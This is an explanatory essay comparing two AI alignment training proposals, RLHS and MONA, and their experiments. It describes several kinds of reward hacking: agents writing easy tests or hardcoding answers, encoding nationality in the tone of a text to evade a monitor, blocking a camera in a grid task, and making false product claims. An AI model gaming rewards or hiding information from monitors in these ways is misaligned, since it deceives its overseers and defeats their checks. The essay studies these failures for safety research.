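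Averaging the utilities doesn't teach the assistant to state its uncertainty, though. Suppose one assistant says the TV "definitely" has 8K and another says "probably", and the customer buys it in both cases. The average utility is the same, so the assistant has no reason to choose the accurate word. If raters also remember the conversation, they may prefer the confident assistant when the TV has 8K and the cautious one when it doesn't. "Definitely" would then win 80% of the pairs, as bolder forecasts do when a program ranks them by their distance from the outcome. Teaching the assistant to choose the accurate word requires a separate reward for calibration, such as a proper scoring rule applied to its stated probabilities.

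### A world model with systematic errors

Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it says. This is true for claims about a product. But the assistant also influences which product the customer buys, and training can teach it to recommend the products that the world model overrates.

Suppose only 60% of TVs with an unspecified resolution have 8K, but the world model gives them 8K in 95% of its simulations. Even after averaging, the $1,010 TV has a simulated utility of 0.90, against 0.72 for the TV with confirmed 8K. Their true utilities are 0.20 and 0.82. More simulations only make the developer more confident in the wrong recommendation. To find such an error, someone has to compare the simulations with real purchases, product by product.

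One experiment tested a weaker world model by using the assistant's own model to simulate the results instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. PPO training then gave a utility of 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71, so the method doesn't need a very accurate simulator in this task. The test doesn't show what happens when the simulator's errors consistently favour certain products. When the assistant's own model runs the simulation, the assistant and the world model may also share the same error, and a false claim based on that error would then seem to come true in the simulation.

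### Results that the rater never sees

Partial hindsight covers only the item the customer bought. Liang and colleagues show how this can fail in an example with three dishwashers. The customer wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. The $950 and $770 models both had them, and the $584 model's description didn't specify whether its racks were adjustable. After training with partial hindsight, the assistant said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and learned that its racks were adjustable.

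The purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, so by this measure it did little harm. But the customer paid $180 too much, which partial hindsight can't reveal. A customer who buys nothing gets no new information, so an assistant that wrongly says no product qualifies can also go uncorrected.

Full hindsight would expose both mistakes, but it raised utility only from 0.18 to 0.23 or 0.24. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the main problem is people's wrong predictions, not the facts that stay hidden afterwards. That seems right for this task, where the customer has one firm requirement and can check it after buying. In medicine, the unobserved result of the treatment the patient turned down may matter more.

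Results can also arrive too late. Liang and colleagues prove that when the rater sees $N$ steps, the difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. Raters who see enough of the future therefore come close to judging the whole of it. The proof covers only the part of the future that is cut off. It assumes that the steps shown are accurate, so it gives no protection against a faulty world model.

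### MONA and forward-looking approval

In the same month, January 2025, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed the opposite approach. It rewards each action by an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it led to. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, because the training is short-sighted but the overseer considers long-term consequences.

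MONA targets reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward for behaviour that its developer doesn't want. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that take several steps, because the overseer may find each step harmless. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

while MONA maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

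where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards are missing from the second formula, so training doesn't reinforce an action for making them easier to get. The paper proves that the agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not the later ones.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the agent's code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The total reward is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests. Under MONA, the agent earns 0.1 for either kind at the step where it writes them, so training doesn't push it towards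 easy ones.

The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the agent hadn't written. Both methods used the same rewards and had ten training runs each.

In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In this artificial data set, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It wrote that an English applicant's accounts called for "careful consideration" but described a Welsh applicant's identical accounts as fine. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the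 accuracy of this agent's decisions but had no effect on the agent trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it isn't an independent training run.

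### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns a plan only if the overseer can see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who disapproved of that move would have trained the agent not to play it. The agent can still outperform its overseer to some degree. If the approval equals the value an expert would get by continuing from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the value under the best possible play, the agent becomes optimal.

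When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still find a planning horizon that gave good performance without reward hacking. As the errors grew, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but planning too far ahead brought the hacking back. They intend MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where developers can still notice and fix most reward hacking.

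MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. After writing its tests, the agent could still write code that prints the expected answer to each one. A false claim about a TV is also a single step, and an agent trained with MONA is still rewarded for it if the overseer believes it. MONA alone therefore wouldn't have prevented the lies in the shopping experiments.

### Where the two proposals conflict

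Farquhar and colleagues reply directly to RLHS. They argue that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking, and that developers should deal with false claims in other ways, such as helping overseers judge each step better.

Their evidence comes from the loan task, where they kept the short-sighted training but replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, because this led the fixed copy to the "correct" decisions. Shortening the agent's planning horizon therefore did not prevent this behaviour once its reward depended on what happened next.

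The paper ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that judgement.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
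6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, since a simulated customer acts on the advice and the result determines the rating. The risk there is that the agent nudges whoever finishes the task. The dishwasher example fits because the assistant left out the cheaper model, the customer mistakenly bought the expensive one, and the result looked fine.

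RLHS and MONA conflict over whether an action's reward may depend on its consequences, but each handles a problem that the other handles poorly. RLHS protects against an assistant that makes a bad choice look good before anyone can check it, while MONA protects against an agent that arranges for the later check to go well. The choice between them depends on whether the agent can influence that check. A chatbot can't change a TV's resolution, so showing the rater the result is useful. An agent that writes its own tests can make them easy, and a rater who saw that they had all passed would approve of them.

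A developer could train a predictor on past results and then have it approve new actions before their results are known. An action's reward would then not depend on its own luck. But the past results would have to measure what the developer wants. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval without saying why.

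Heath tried a simple version of such a predictor in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference served as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has already recognised as hacks, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it works when nobody can recognise them.
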